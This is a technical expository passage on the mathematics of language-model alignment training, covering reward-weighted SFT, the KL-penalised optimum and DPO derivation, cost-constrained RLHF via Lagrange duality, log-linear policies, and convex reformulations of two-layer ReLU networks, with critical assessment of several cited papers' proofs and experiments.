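Many developers use a procedure closer to SFT: sample responses from the current model, keep or weight them by reward, fine-tune on the result for a while, and repeat. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, analyse a version that takes $S$ gradient steps before drawing new samples. If $q$ is the policy that produced the samples, each round maximises

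$$\sum_a q(a)\,r(a)\,\log\pi_\theta(a).$$

This is a reward-weighted SFT objective. When the rewards are nonnegative, it is concave in the logits, with Hessian $-R(q)\,(\mathrm{diag}(\pi)-\pi\pi^\top)$, where $R(q)$ is the expected reward of the sampling policy. At the start of a round, its gradient equals the ordinary policy gradient. With $S=1$, the method is REINFORCE, a policy-gradient algorithm. With larger $S$, each round is a concave problem, but the sequence of rounds needs a separate proof.

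Wang and colleagues show that, for bandits with free logits, exact expectations and positive rewards, the policy converges to the best action for any fixed $S$ and a small enough step size. The gap eventually shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ and no faster, where $T$ is the total number of gradient steps. The choice of $S$ affects only how long it takes to reach this rate.

That initial phase can take longer than the rest of training. Suppose the best of $K\ge3$ actions starts with a small probability $x$. REINFORCE with fresh samples at every step needs at least on the order of $x^{-(K-1)}$ steps. With $S$ of order $1/x$, on the order of $x^{-1}\log(1/x)$ steps are enough. For three actions and $x=0.001$, ignoring constants, fresh sampling needs a million steps and the larger $S$ needs about 7,000. In simulations with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0.3, fresh sampling stalled on the second-best action,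 0.3 below the optimal reward, while $S=512$ came close to the optimum.

Stale samples help because each round moves the policy toward a target formed by multiplying every action's probability by its reward and rescaling. This always raises the best action's probability relative to the others, even when that action is rare. Policy gradient with fresh samples follows the locally steepest direction and can at first lower the best action's probability, as in the 7,000-step example. With only two actions, this initial drop cannot happen, and stale samples only slow training because their weights lag behind the improving policy.

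The concavity depends on the rewards being nonnegative. Most policy-gradient methods subtract the average reward to reduce noise, which leaves the expected gradient unchanged if the samples are fresh but not if they are stale. With stale samples, the weights $q(a)\,(r(a)-R(q))$ sum to zero, so the curvature cancels and the objective becomes linear in the logits, with no maximum. Some other restraint, such as clipping or a KL penalty, then has to stop the update.

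Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, treat the limit in which each round fits its target exactly. For bandits, the number of rounds needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward is at most about

$$\frac{\log\big((1-D)/(D\varepsilon)\big)}{\log(r_1/r_2)},$$

where $D$ is the best action's initial probability and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two highest rewards, with $r_1$ at most 1. If $D=0.001$, $r_1=1$ and $r_2=0.7$, then 33 rounds bring the policy within 0.01. They also prove convergence for multi-step decision problems, always to the best policy among the actions that the initial policy could take.

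With verifiable rewards, $r_2$ is zero, and one exact round is enough because the new policy is the old one restricted to its correct responses. The factor $p$ then no longer slows the optimisation, but it still determines how many responses the model has to sample. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has to generate 10,000 responses, on average, for each correct one it can train on.

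## Optimising over all possible policies

Expected reward is linear in the response probabilities, although it is not concave in the logits. Suppose that training could set the probability of every response directly, as long as the probabilities for each prompt are nonnegative and add up to 1. Any weighted average of two policies is also a policy, so the set of policies is convex. The RLHF objective has a single maximum over this set, and a short formula gives the policy that attains it.

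### The reference policy, reweighted

For a single prompt, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} .$$

The first sum is linear in the probabilities. The second derivative of the KL divergence with respect to $\pi(y)$ is $1/\pi(y)$, which is never less than 1, so the penalty is strongly convex and $J$ has exactly one maximiser. Lambert finds it by folding the reward into the logarithm. Let

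$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The objective then becomes $J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Only the last term depends on the policy, and it is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. So the optimum is the reference policy with each probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and the results rescaled to add up to 1. Any other policy scores lower by exactly $\beta$ times its KL divergence from $\pi^*$.

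Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy, with rewards 1 and 0, and $\beta=0.5$. The better response's weight grows by a factor of $e^2\approx 7.39$, so its optimal probability is $7.39/8.39 = 0.881$. With $\beta=1$ it would be 0.731, and with $\beta=0.1$ it would be 0.99995. If the reference policy instead gave the better response a probability of only 1%, the optimum at $\beta=0.5$ would give it 6.9%.

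For a real language model, $Z$ is a sum over every possible response, and there are far too many responses to compute it. RLHF and DPO are two ways of approximating $\pi^*$ without computing $Z$.

### Deriving DPO

Taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$ and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

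The last term cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, which leaves $\beta$ times the difference between the two responses' log-ratios. DPO replaces $\pi^*$ with the trained policy $\pi_\theta$ and maximises the likelihood of the observed choices.

In the two-response example, the log-ratios are $\log(0.881/0.5)=0.566$ and $\log(0.119/0.5)=-1.434$. Half their difference is 1, which is the true reward gap. Bradley–Terry then predicts that people prefer the better response 73% of the time. If the labels match that proportion, the DPO loss is lowest when the policy gives the better response a probability of 0.881, as in RLHF.

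This argument assumes that the network can represent $\pi^*$, that training finds it, and that the Bradley–Terry model holds. The last assumption fails if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because no reward reproduces those choices.

The remaining premise is that the data cover the responses, with enough labels to estimate how often people prefer each one. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities the policy gives the two responses in a pair. If a third response never appears in the data, the policy can move 90% of the probability to it and split the other 10% between the pair in the same ratio as before, without changing the loss. Lambert points to a DPO run on Olmo 1B, a small open model, in which the margin between preferred and rejected responses widened while the log-probability of the preferred responses could still drift down.

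Although DPO comes from a convex problem, its loss is not convex in the probabilities. For $\beta<1$, it is concave in the rejected response's probability if the preferred response's probability is fixed. The loss is convex in whole-response logits, as explained in the previous section.

### Must the optimal policy agree with the labellers?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that DPO also implicitly assumes that the RLHF-optimal policy makes the preferred response more likely than the rejected one. The difference in log-probability between the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$ is $\delta_\pi = \log\pi(y_w\mid x) - \log\pi(y_l\mid x)$. The formula for $\pi^*$ implies that $\delta_\pi$ under the optimal policy equals its value under the reference policy plus the reward gap divided by $\beta$. This sum is negative if the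 reference policy favours the rejected response strongly enough, as in the 1% example, where the optimal policy still produces the worse response 93% of the time.

The failure they describe happens where $\delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}<\delta_\pi<0$. A policy in this region has a lower DPO loss than the reference policy but is still more likely to produce the rejected response. The pair's weight in the gradient also shrinks as the policy improves, which slows training, although the weight never reaches zero. In the 1% example, it falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.09 when the two responses become equally likely.

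Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF have equivalent objectives if and only if $\delta_{\pi^*}>0$ for every pair, but the "only if" part does not follow. They acknowledge in their appendix that the substitution behind DPO is valid whatever the sign of $\delta_{\pi^*}$. Their proof then raises the preferred response's probability slightly above its value under $\pi^*$ and notes that the DPO loss falls. This step doesn't use the assumption that $\delta_{\pi^*}$ is negative, so if it were valid, it would also show that the methods disagree when $\delta_{\pi^*}$ is positive.

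The labels determine whether the two objectives have the same optimum. If each pair has many labels in the Bradley–Terry proportions, the DPO loss is lowest at $\pi^*$, even where $\pi^*$ favours the worse response. If each pair has a single label, the loss keeps falling as $\delta_\pi$ grows, so DPO has no finite optimum, however good the reference policy is. The condition on $\delta_{\pi^*}$ still identifies the pairs that the KL-penalised optimum itself ranks wrongly.

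In an experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and $\beta=0.1$, 45.5% of pairs violated the condition. The reward term averaged 0.20, while $\delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$ had a standard deviation of 46.69. Much of this spread probably comes from differences in response length, because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. The reward scale is doubtful because an average term of 0.20 means a reward gap of 0.02, at which the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people choose the better response only 50.5% of the time.

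Their remedy, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), adds $\gamma$ times the average $\delta_\pi$ to the RLHF objective, which makes it no longer concave. The new term contains $-\gamma\log\pi(y_l\mid x)$, which grows without limit as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, so the objective has no maximum. Their formula for the "optimal" policy is only a condition for a zero gradient. The resulting loss is the DPO loss with a margin of $\gamma\,(1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)+1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x))$ subtracted inside the sigmoid. These reciprocals are enormous for responses hundreds of tokens long, so the loss as written gives every pair almost full weight in the gradient throughout training.

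The proof that CPO avoids the failure region also needs linearity. Its conclusion that gradient descent reaches the global optimum is based on the loss being convex in the log-probabilities, but gradient descent updates the weights, and the loss may not be convex in those. The conclusion would follow if $\delta_\pi$ were linear in the weights, as it is when a linear layer on fixed features scores whole responses. For networks in general, Yang and colleagues claim only convergence to a stationary point, which could lie inside the failure region.

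CPO did perform well in their experiments. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, it won 32.6% of comparisons against DPO's 28.9%. They also deliberately worsened the reference policy by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20% of the data, then trained on the rest. DPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was then 17.2%, and CPO's 27.6%. However, a version of DPO that replaced negative values of $\delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$ with zero scored 23.9%, against 34.0% for CPO with an uncorrupted reference. That version already removes the negative targets that cause the problem according to the theory, so CPO's advantage over it must have another source.

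A second proposal, E-CPOC, instead imposes the hard constraint that $\delta_\pi$ be at least some margin $m>0$ for every pair. This is the same as $\pi(y_w\mid x)\ge e^{m}\,\pi(y_l\mid x)$, which is linear in the probabilities, so the problem remains convex. The paper that proposes E-CPOC does not yet include experiments on it.

### A limit on cost

A more common use of constraints is to make a model as helpful as possible while limiting harm. Let $c(x,y)$ be a response's cost, for example a harmfulness score, and let $b$ be the highest acceptable average:

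$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb E_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E_\pi[c]\le b .$$

Expected cost is linear in the probabilities, so the policies that respect the limit form a convex set. Lagrange duality replaces the limit with a price $\lambda\ge0$ per unit of cost, called the multiplier:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb E_\pi[r-\lambda c] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \lambda b .$$

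At a fixed price this is ordinary RLHF with reward $r-\lambda c$, so the best policy, $\pi_\lambda$, is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{(r-\lambda c)/\beta}$. The value it achieves is the dual function,

$$D(\lambda) = \beta\,\mathbb E_x\Big[\log \mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\, e^{(r-\lambda c)/\beta}\Big] + \lambda b .$$

$D$ is convex because it is a maximum of functions that are linear in $\lambda$. Its slope is $b$ minus the expected cost of $\pi_\lambda$, so its minimum is at the $\lambda$ where that cost equals $b$, or at zero if the unconstrained optimum already satisfies the limit.

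We can add a cost limit to the earlier example with $\beta=0.5$ and two equally likely responses. The better response has cost 1, the other has cost 0, and the expected cost may not exceed 0.7. Without the constraint, the better response has probability 0.881, so the expected cost exceeds this limit. With multiplier $\lambda$, its probability is $\sigma((1-\lambda)/0.5)$, which equals 0.7 when $\lambda = 1-0.5\log(7/3)\approx0.576$. The constraint lowers the optimal objective from 0.717 to 0.659. The multiplier is also the rate at which the optimal objective rises as the limit is loosened, so raising the limit by 0.01 would add about 0.006.

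The dual function is never below the best objective achievable within the limit. Strong duality means that its minimum equals that objective, so optimising with the right multiplier solves the original problem. Strong duality holds over all policies if at least one policy keeps every cost strictly below its limit. The reason can be seen in a plot where each policy is a point, with its expected cost on the horizontal axis and its KL-penalised reward on the vertical axis. Mixing two policies averages their costs and gives at least the average of their penalised rewards, so the upper edge of the plot is concave. A straight line can therefore touch the edge at any point without crossing it, and the multiplier is the slope of the line that touches it at cost $b$.

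### Setting the price before training

The dual function can be estimated using only samples from the reference policy, so a developer can find the multiplier before training anything. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) developed a method based on this in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*. They drew 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model, scored them for helpfulness and safety, and minimised the dual function, which has one variable per constraint. They then trained the model once, running DPO on pairs labelled using the combined reward.

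They expressed each constraint as a minimum improvement in the average safety score and tried eight targets between −1.4 and 5.4. The trained models' improvements were close to the predictions. However, the same safety model provided both the training signal and the final score, so the test measures how well the optimisation worked rather than how safe the models were.

A variant of the method needs no scoring models because it uses the log-ratios of DPO-trained models as rewards, relying directly on the identity behind DPO. The variant did slightly worse, which Huang and colleagues attribute mainly to inaccurate log-ratios. With fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, the estimated multiplier was too high, especially for strict targets, probably because a small sample contains too few of the very safe responses that a strict target needs.

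### Oscillation around the optimum

Many developers instead adjust the multiplier during training. This primal–dual approach updates the policy with a gradient step at the current multiplier, and raises the multiplier if the constraint is violated or lowers it if there is slack. The policy and multiplier can circle the optimum without converging. The simplest case is $\min_v\max_u uv$, whose solution is $(0,0)$. Each simultaneous gradient step of size $\alpha$ on both variables multiplies their distance from the solution by $\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$. With $\alpha=0.1$, the distance grows by 64% in 100 steps.

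Convergence proofs for such methods often cover only the average of all the policies visited, but developers deploy the last one. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, add a trial step to each update of the policy and the Lagrange multiplier. The trial step for each uses the other's previous value, and the real step uses the trial values. They prove that, when optimising over all policies, the last policy and multiplier converge to the optimum, with an error bound that shrinks by a constant factor per round. The proof assumes strict feasibility, bounded rewards, and a reference policy that gives every response at least some minimum probability.

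They illustrate this with two responses, $\beta=0.05$, and a limit on the better response's probability of 0.3, equal to its reference probability. With step sizes of 0.6, the standard method oscillates and the optimistic one converges. This difference depends largely on the step size. Linearising the simultaneous updates around the optimum shows that the standard method also converges locally if both step sizes are below $0.05/(0.3\times0.7)\approx0.24$, because the KL penalty damps the oscillation unless the steps are too large.

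For network weights, Li and colleagues prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of the optimum. Its radius can be up to $2/(1-\rho)$ times a per-step error term, where $\rho$ is the factor by which the bound shrinks each round. If $\rho=0.99$, the radius can be up to 200 times that term. Their assumptions limit how far noise can move each weight update from the exact one. But an exact weight update matches the policy-space update only when every response has its own free logit, and none of the listed assumptions limits the mismatch in a real network.

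The language-model experiment used the same Alpaca model and PPO-style updates, but applied the prediction step only to the Lagrange multiplier for the safety limit. The optimistic version met the limit with competitive rewards, while the standard version ended with worse safety. The experiment deliberately used large step sizes to make the standard method unstable, so the result shows that the optimistic version is more robust, not that it outperforms a well-tuned baseline.

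### What a network can attain

The formula specifies the best policy, but not the path gradient descent takes through the weights or whether any setting of the weights produces that policy. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) leaves the extension to parametrised policies to future work, because the constrained problem can then be nonconvex.

Strong duality can fail when the attainable policies do not form a convex set. Suppose that, in the example with a cost limit of 0.7, the network can represent only two policies, which choose the better response with probability 0.5 or 0.881. Only the first satisfies the limit, and its objective value is 0.5. The lowest dual value is 0.614, which leaves a duality gap of 0.114. It occurs at a Lagrange multiplier of about 0.57, where the two policies have equal Lagrangian values. Neither policy has a cost of exactly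 0.7. Choosing between them at random for each prompt could achieve that, but the network cannot represent the resulting policy.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, bound this gap. Their parametrisation gap $\nu$ measures how closely the network can imitate an arbitrary policy. For every policy $\pi$, some setting of the weights must bring the sum of absolute differences in probability within $\nu$ on every prompt, and must also match the KL divergence from the reference policy to within $\nu$. Let $M$ bound the size of the reward and of the constraint function. With a single constraint, they prove that

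$$0 \;\le\; \text{duality gap} \;\le\; (M+\beta+M\lambda_\nu)\,\nu,$$

where $\lambda_\nu$ is the best multiplier for a slightly stricter limit. *ConstrainedSQL* (2025), which trains models to write database queries, contains a similar theorem: if the parametrisation gap is zero, so is the duality gap, even though the problem is nonconvex in the weights.

The trained policy can violate the limit even when the duality gap is small. Zhang and colleagues therefore also bound the errors in reward and in the constraint, and both bounds are of order $\sqrt\nu$. In the running example with $\nu=0.01$, the duality gap is at most about 0.021, but the expected cost can differ from 0.7 by up to 0.144. Reducing that error tenfold requires a parametrisation gap 100 times smaller.

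Experiments testing the theory compared the one-shot method with a "multi-shot" version that retrains the policy, measures its safety, adjusts the multiplier and repeats. Both used the same Alpaca model and the same total number of training epochs. With safety targets from 3 to 9, the one-shot method fell short of the lower targets and overshot the higher ones. The multi-shot method stayed closer to the targets and was more helpful at the same level of safety. The bounds don't predict this advantage, since both methods have errors of order $\sqrt\nu$ and the multi-shot bound is generally looser. A simpler explanation is that measuring the trained model lets the multi-shot method correct errors from any source, including imperfect training.

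Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, $\nu$ cannot be small for a real network, although they argue that large networks can approximate any function and that aligned models stay close to their reference policies. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ prompts of ten tokens, and so $2^{10^{47}}$ policies that give a fixed yes or no answer to each prompt. A network with a trillion 16-bit weights has at most $2^{1.6\times10^{13}}$ settings. At least one of these policies must therefore be at a distance of at least 1 from everything the network can represent, where the maximum distance is 2.

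The theory can still hold despite this objection because it doesn't require the network to represent arbitrary policies. The dual functions over policies and over weights are close if the network can approximate the reweighted policies $\pi_\lambda$ on average over prompts. With a moderate $\beta$, these stay near the reference policy, which the network already represents. This weaker condition is much more plausible, but the experiments do not measure it separately from training error. It also concerns only the best available weights, and finding them means maximising the Lagrangian over the weights, which is still a nonconvex problem.

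## The log-linear policy, with fixed features and linear weights

Results about all possible policies leave out the weights. The simplest model that puts them back, and still keeps SFT and DPO convex, describes each response by a fixed list of numbers, called its features, and scores the response by a weighted sum of them. Let $\phi(x,y)$ be the feature vector of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The policy is a softmax of the scores:

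$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(\theta\cdot\phi(x,y')\big)}.$$

This policy is called log-linear because the logarithm of each probability is linear in $\theta$, apart from the normaliser, which is the same for every response to a prompt. If each response has its own feature, equal to 1 for that response and 0 for all others, then $\theta$ is a list of free logits. With fewer features than responses, responses share weights, so training on one prompt also changes the policy on others.

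Lin, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, call this class a standard setup in theoretical work. They use it to analyse how a model trained on preferences in several languages adapts to a new language with little data. The assumptions are as follows:

- The features are fixed. Training can change how much politeness counts towards a response's score, but not how the features measure politeness.
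- The features are bounded, so no feature vector is longer than some constant $B$.
- The number of possible responses is finite. This is also true of a language model with a maximum response length, but a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens, so nobody can compute the normaliser.
- Each complete response has one feature vector, and all responses to a prompt have the same normaliser. A language model instead builds its response token by token and normalises at every step.

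The KL-penalised optimum $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}/Z$ is realisable in this class if the reference policy is log-linear with weights $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ and the reward is a weighted sum $w\cdot\phi(x,y)$ of the same features. The optimum is then log-linear with weights $\theta_{\text{ref}}+w/\beta$. Expected reward is still not concave in $\theta$, because the two-response example is a log-linear policy with one feature and its expected reward is $\sigma(z)$.

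### The two Hessians

The SFT loss on one example is $-\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)+\log\sum_{y'}\exp(\theta\cdot\phi(x,y'))$. Its gradient is the policy's average feature vector minus the target's, so at a minimum the two agree on average over the dataset. Differentiating again gives

$$\nabla^2_\theta\,\ell_{\text{SFT}} = \mathrm{Cov}_{y'\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\phi(x,y')\big].$$

This is the covariance matrix of the features of a response drawn from the policy, so it has no negative eigenvalues and the loss is convex. Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026) show in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* that no eigenvalue exceeds $B^2$, so the loss is also smooth.

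For DPO, write $\Delta\phi = \phi(x,y_w)-\phi(x,y_l)$ for the difference between the preferred and rejected responses' features. Both responses answer the same prompt, so their normalisers cancel, as do those of the reference policy. The DPO margin is then linear in the weights:

$$h = \beta\,(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})\cdot\Delta\phi, \qquad \ell_{\text{DPO}} = \log(1+e^{-h}), \qquad \nabla^2_\theta\,\ell_{\text{DPO}} = \beta^2\,\sigma(h)\big(1-\sigma(h)\big)\,\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top .$$

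For log-linear policies, DPO is therefore logistic regression on feature differences. Lin and colleagues treat the reference policy's log-ratio as a constant offset in the margin, so the reference policy need not be log-linear.

The SFT Hessian involves every response the policy might give, while the DPO Hessian involves only the two in the pair. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with features $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,0)$, and $\theta=\theta_{\text{ref}}=(0,0)$. The SFT Hessian has eigenvalues 1/3 and 1/9, so the SFT loss curves upwards in every direction. With $\beta=0.1$ and a comparison between the first two responses, the DPO Hessian has eigenvalues 0.005 and 0. Moving $\theta$ along the flat direction, $(1,1)$, changes the third response's probability without changing the DPO loss, as in the earlier example of a response missing from the data.

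### Flat directions and minimisers at infinity

A direction $v$ in weight space is flat for DPO if $v\cdot\Delta\phi=0$ for every pair in the dataset. With 4,096 features and 1,000 pairs, at least 3,096 independent directions are flat for DPO. A direction $v$ is flat for SFT if, on each training prompt, moving along $v$ changes every response's score by the same amount.

Gradient descent leaves the weights at their initial values along the flat directions, because the gradient is a linear combination of the feature differences in the data. On a new prompt whose features have a component in those directions, the trained policy therefore depends partly on the initial weights.

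As in ordinary logistic regression, the DPO loss has no finite minimiser if the data are separable, meaning that some $\theta$ gives $\theta\cdot\Delta\phi>0$ for every pair. The data are always separable when the feature differences are linearly independent, which is possible only if there are no more pairs than features. They are often separable with more pairs too. If the differences are in general position and the labels are coin flips, a classical counting argument shows that the data are separable with probability 1/2 when there are twice as many pairs as features. With 4,096 features, for example, there would be an even chance of fitting 8,192 random preferences perfectly.

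Theorists usually rule out both problems by assuming bounded weights and coverage. For coverage, Lin and colleagues require every eigenvalue of the average of $\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top$ to be at least some $\nu>0$. This removes the flat directions, and the bound on the weights stops the margin from growing without limit, so the loss is strongly convex on the allowed set.

However, the strong convexity can be very weak. Lin and colleagues scale the features so that $\|\phi\|\le1$. Then $\|\Delta\phi\|^2\le4$, so the eigenvalues sum to at most 4 and the smallest is at most $4/d$ for $d$ features. With 4,096 features, $\nu$ is at most about 0.001. Their error bound for DPO is proportional to $1/\nu^3$, which is then at least a billion. A smaller step size in the inner loop of their method reduces the error but requires more iterations. Their experiments used networks with 270 million and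 7.1 billion parameters, to which the theorem does not directly apply.

### When the policy chooses its own comparisons

The DPO Hessian above applies only to a fixed dataset. In online preference learning, the current policy generates the responses that labellers compare, and the loss is then nonconvex even for a log-linear policy.

An example with two responses shows this. Let $\theta$ be the good response's logit minus the bad one's, with $\theta=0$ for the reference policy, and suppose that labellers prefer the good response more than half the time. When the policy samples the same response twice, the margin is zero and the loss is $\log2$. As $\theta$ goes to plus or minus infinity, almost every pair consists of two identical responses, so the average loss tends to $\log2$. For small positive $\theta$, the average loss is below $\log2$. A convex function that is bounded on the whole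 line must be constant, so this loss is not convex.

Li and colleagues study a version that guards against unreliable labels. If the true preference probabilities can differ from the observed ones by up to $\rho$, the worst-case loss is the ordinary loss plus $\rho\beta R(\theta)$, where $R(\theta)$ is the average absolute difference between two sampled responses' log-ratios to the reference policy. When only two responses are possible, $R(\theta)=2|\theta|\,\sigma(\theta)\,\sigma(-\theta)$, which is 0 at $\theta=0$, 0.393 at 1 and 0.420 at 2. The value at 1 exceeds the average of the values at 0 and 2, so $R$ is not convex.

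They prove that the penalty is weakly convex, meaning that adding a large enough quadratic makes it convex. Assuming also that the ordinary loss is smooth, they use this to prove convergence to the neighbourhood of a nearly stationary point, which need not be a global minimum.

In an experiment with 12 candidate responses per prompt and 7 features, the robust method reduced $R$ from 0.49 to 0.0025. Its loss under the true preferences was 0.6931, compared with 0.6923 for ordinary training. A policy identical to the reference would also have a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.6931$.

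### Does training only the output layer fit the model?

The usual argument for applying the log-linear policy to language models concerns the output layer, a matrix that converts the network's final hidden state into logits. Fernando and colleagues, who use the policy to study forgetting, remark that it fully describes a language model if only the output layer is trained. For other kinds of training, they say only that they expect it to give useful insight, and they test their conclusions by experiment.

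Let $\psi_t$ be the frozen hidden state at position $t$, which depends on the prompt and the preceding tokens, and let $w_k$ be the output layer's weights for token $k$. The log-probability of a response is

$$\log\pi_W(y\mid x) = \sum_t\Big[w_{y_t}\cdot\psi_t - \log\sum_k e^{\,w_k\cdot\psi_t}\Big].$$

The SFT loss is convex in the logits, and the logits are linear in $W$, so the loss is also convex in $W$. The output-layer argument therefore applies to SFT at each token.

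It fails for DPO, whose loss, as noted earlier, is not convex in token logits. There is a separate normaliser at every position, and each depends on the tokens before it. Let $A_w$ and $A_l$ be the sums of the log-normalisers along the preferred and rejected responses. The margin is

$$h = \beta\,\big[\text{linear in } W - A_w(W) + A_l(W)\big] + \text{constant}.$$

The normalisers cancel at each token up to and including the first on which the two responses differ, because the preceding text is the same, but they do not cancel after that. The loss $\log(1+e^{-h})$ is convex and decreasing in $h$, so it would be convex in $W$ if $h$ were concave in $W$. The term $-A_w$ is concave, but $A_l$ is convex, so $h$ may not be concave.

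For example, suppose only two tokens are possible at a late position in the rejected response. The token that appears has logit $u$ and the alternative has logit 0. If $\beta=1$ and everything else in the margin cancels, then $h=-\log\sigma(u)$ and the loss is $\log(1+\sigma(u))$. The loss is 0.018, 0.405 and 0.684 at $u=-4$, 0 and 4, respectively. The average of the two end values is 0.351, which is less than the middle value, so the loss is not convex.

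Changing the output layer alone can produce exactly this curve. If the hidden state at that position is not a linear combination of the hidden states at the other positions, moving $W$ in some direction changes $u$ but no other logit in either response. Such a direction usually exists if the hidden states have thousands of dimensions and the responses have only a few hundred tokens.

Nor is the problem confined to unusual weights. When DPO starts, the policy equals the reference and $h=0$. If a late token in the rejected response has probability $p$, the second derivative of the loss with respect to its logit is

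$$\frac{\beta(1-p)}{4}\,\big[\beta(1-p)-2p\big].$$

This is negative whenever $p$ exceeds $\beta/(2+\beta)$. With $\beta=0.1$, the threshold is about 5%, and most tokens in a fluent response probably have a higher probability than that. DPO on the output layer therefore normally starts in a nonconvex region. This invalidates proofs that rely on convexity, but gradient descent does not get stuck in the two-token example, because the loss always falls as $u$ decreases.

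The log-linear model is exact for DPO when every response is a single token, as in multiple-choice questions, or when the two responses differ only in their last token. It also fits a reward model whose only trained part is a linear head on one frozen hidden state per response. A reward has no normaliser, so the Bradley–Terry loss is logistic regression on differences between hidden states.

Li and colleagues acknowledge in the limitations section of *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment* that their curvature and convergence bounds do not directly cover autoregressive transformers. The log-ratios of a neural policy are nonlinear in the weights, which breaks the bounds. Their formula for the worst-case loss still applies because it requires only well-defined likelihood ratios.

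### A convex program for a two-layer network

One can attach a small trainable part whose training problem is convex by construction, instead of simplifying a language model until its loss is convex. This part need not be linear in its inputs. Pilanci and Ergen (2020) showed in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers* that training a two-layer network of rectified linear units (ReLUs) is equivalent to a convex problem in different variables. A ReLU outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

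The two-weight network $f(x)=abx$ shows the main idea without the ReLUs. Add weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to its loss:

$$(ab-1)^2+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(a^2+b^2).$$

For a given product $c=ab$, the sum $a^2+b^2$ is at least $2|c|$, with equality when $|a|=|b|$. Minimising over $a$ and $b$ for each $c$ leaves $(c-1)^2+\lambda|c|$, which is convex in $c$. Any minimiser $c$ gives optimal weights with $|a|=|b|=\sqrt{|c|}$ and signs chosen so that $ab=c$.

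ReLUs add a further difficulty because each hidden unit is on for some inputs and off for others. Let the rows of $X$ be the $n$ training inputs, and let the diagonal matrix $D$ represent a unit's on–off pattern, with 1 for each input on which the unit is on and 0 for the rest. A unit with input weights $u$ has outputs $DXu$ on the training data, which are linear in $u$ as long as the pattern stays the same.

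Now list all the patterns $D_1,\dots,D_P$ that a unit could have. Units with the same pattern and the same sign of output weight can be merged by multiplying each unit's input weights by the size of its output weight and adding up the results. This gives one vector $v_i$ for the positive units with pattern $i$ and another, $w_i$, for the negative ones. With $s$ as the vector of training targets, the problem becomes

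$$\min_{v,w}\;\tfrac12\Big\|\sum_i D_iX(v_i-w_i)-s\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_i\big(\|v_i\|+\|w_i\|\big),$$

subject to $(2D_i-I)Xv_i\ge0$ and $(2D_i-I)Xw_i\ge0$. The constraints ensure that each vector really produces its assigned pattern. The fit is quadratic, the penalty is convex and the constraints are linear, so the whole problem is convex. The penalty also drives most of the vectors to exactly zero, and each nonzero vector becomes one hidden unit in the final network.

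Pilanci and Ergen prove that this problem has the same optimal value as the original one if the network has enough hidden units, with at most $n+1$ required. The theorem does not imply that gradient descent on the original weights reaches this optimum. Pilanci and Ergen report numerical examples in which ordinary training ended at a worse solution.

The number of patterns limits the exact method. Each pattern is a way of splitting the inputs with a plane through the origin, so the count follows from the same argument as the separability result above. It can reach about $5\times10^{19}$ for 1,000 inputs with 9 features, and it can have more than 6,000 digits for 59,045 inputs with 4,096 features. The running time grows polynomially with the number of inputs when the number of features is fixed, but exponentially with the number of features. Pilanci and Ergen note that this exponential growth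 cannot be avoided unless P = NP.

In practice, researchers sample a manageable number of random patterns. The reduced problem is still convex, but the equivalence theorem no longer guarantees that its optimum matches the network's. Because the patterns are fixed in advance, the model is again linear on fixed features. These features are copies of the input with different examples switched off, and training determines which copies the model uses.

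*Global Optimality Beyond Two Layers* (2021) extended the approach to deeper ReLU networks. Its approximate convex program trained faster than the original network on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, and was at least as accurate. These reformulations rely on ReLUs being piecewise linear, so they do not carry over directly to a transformer's attention layers.

### COALA: a convex head on a frozen language model

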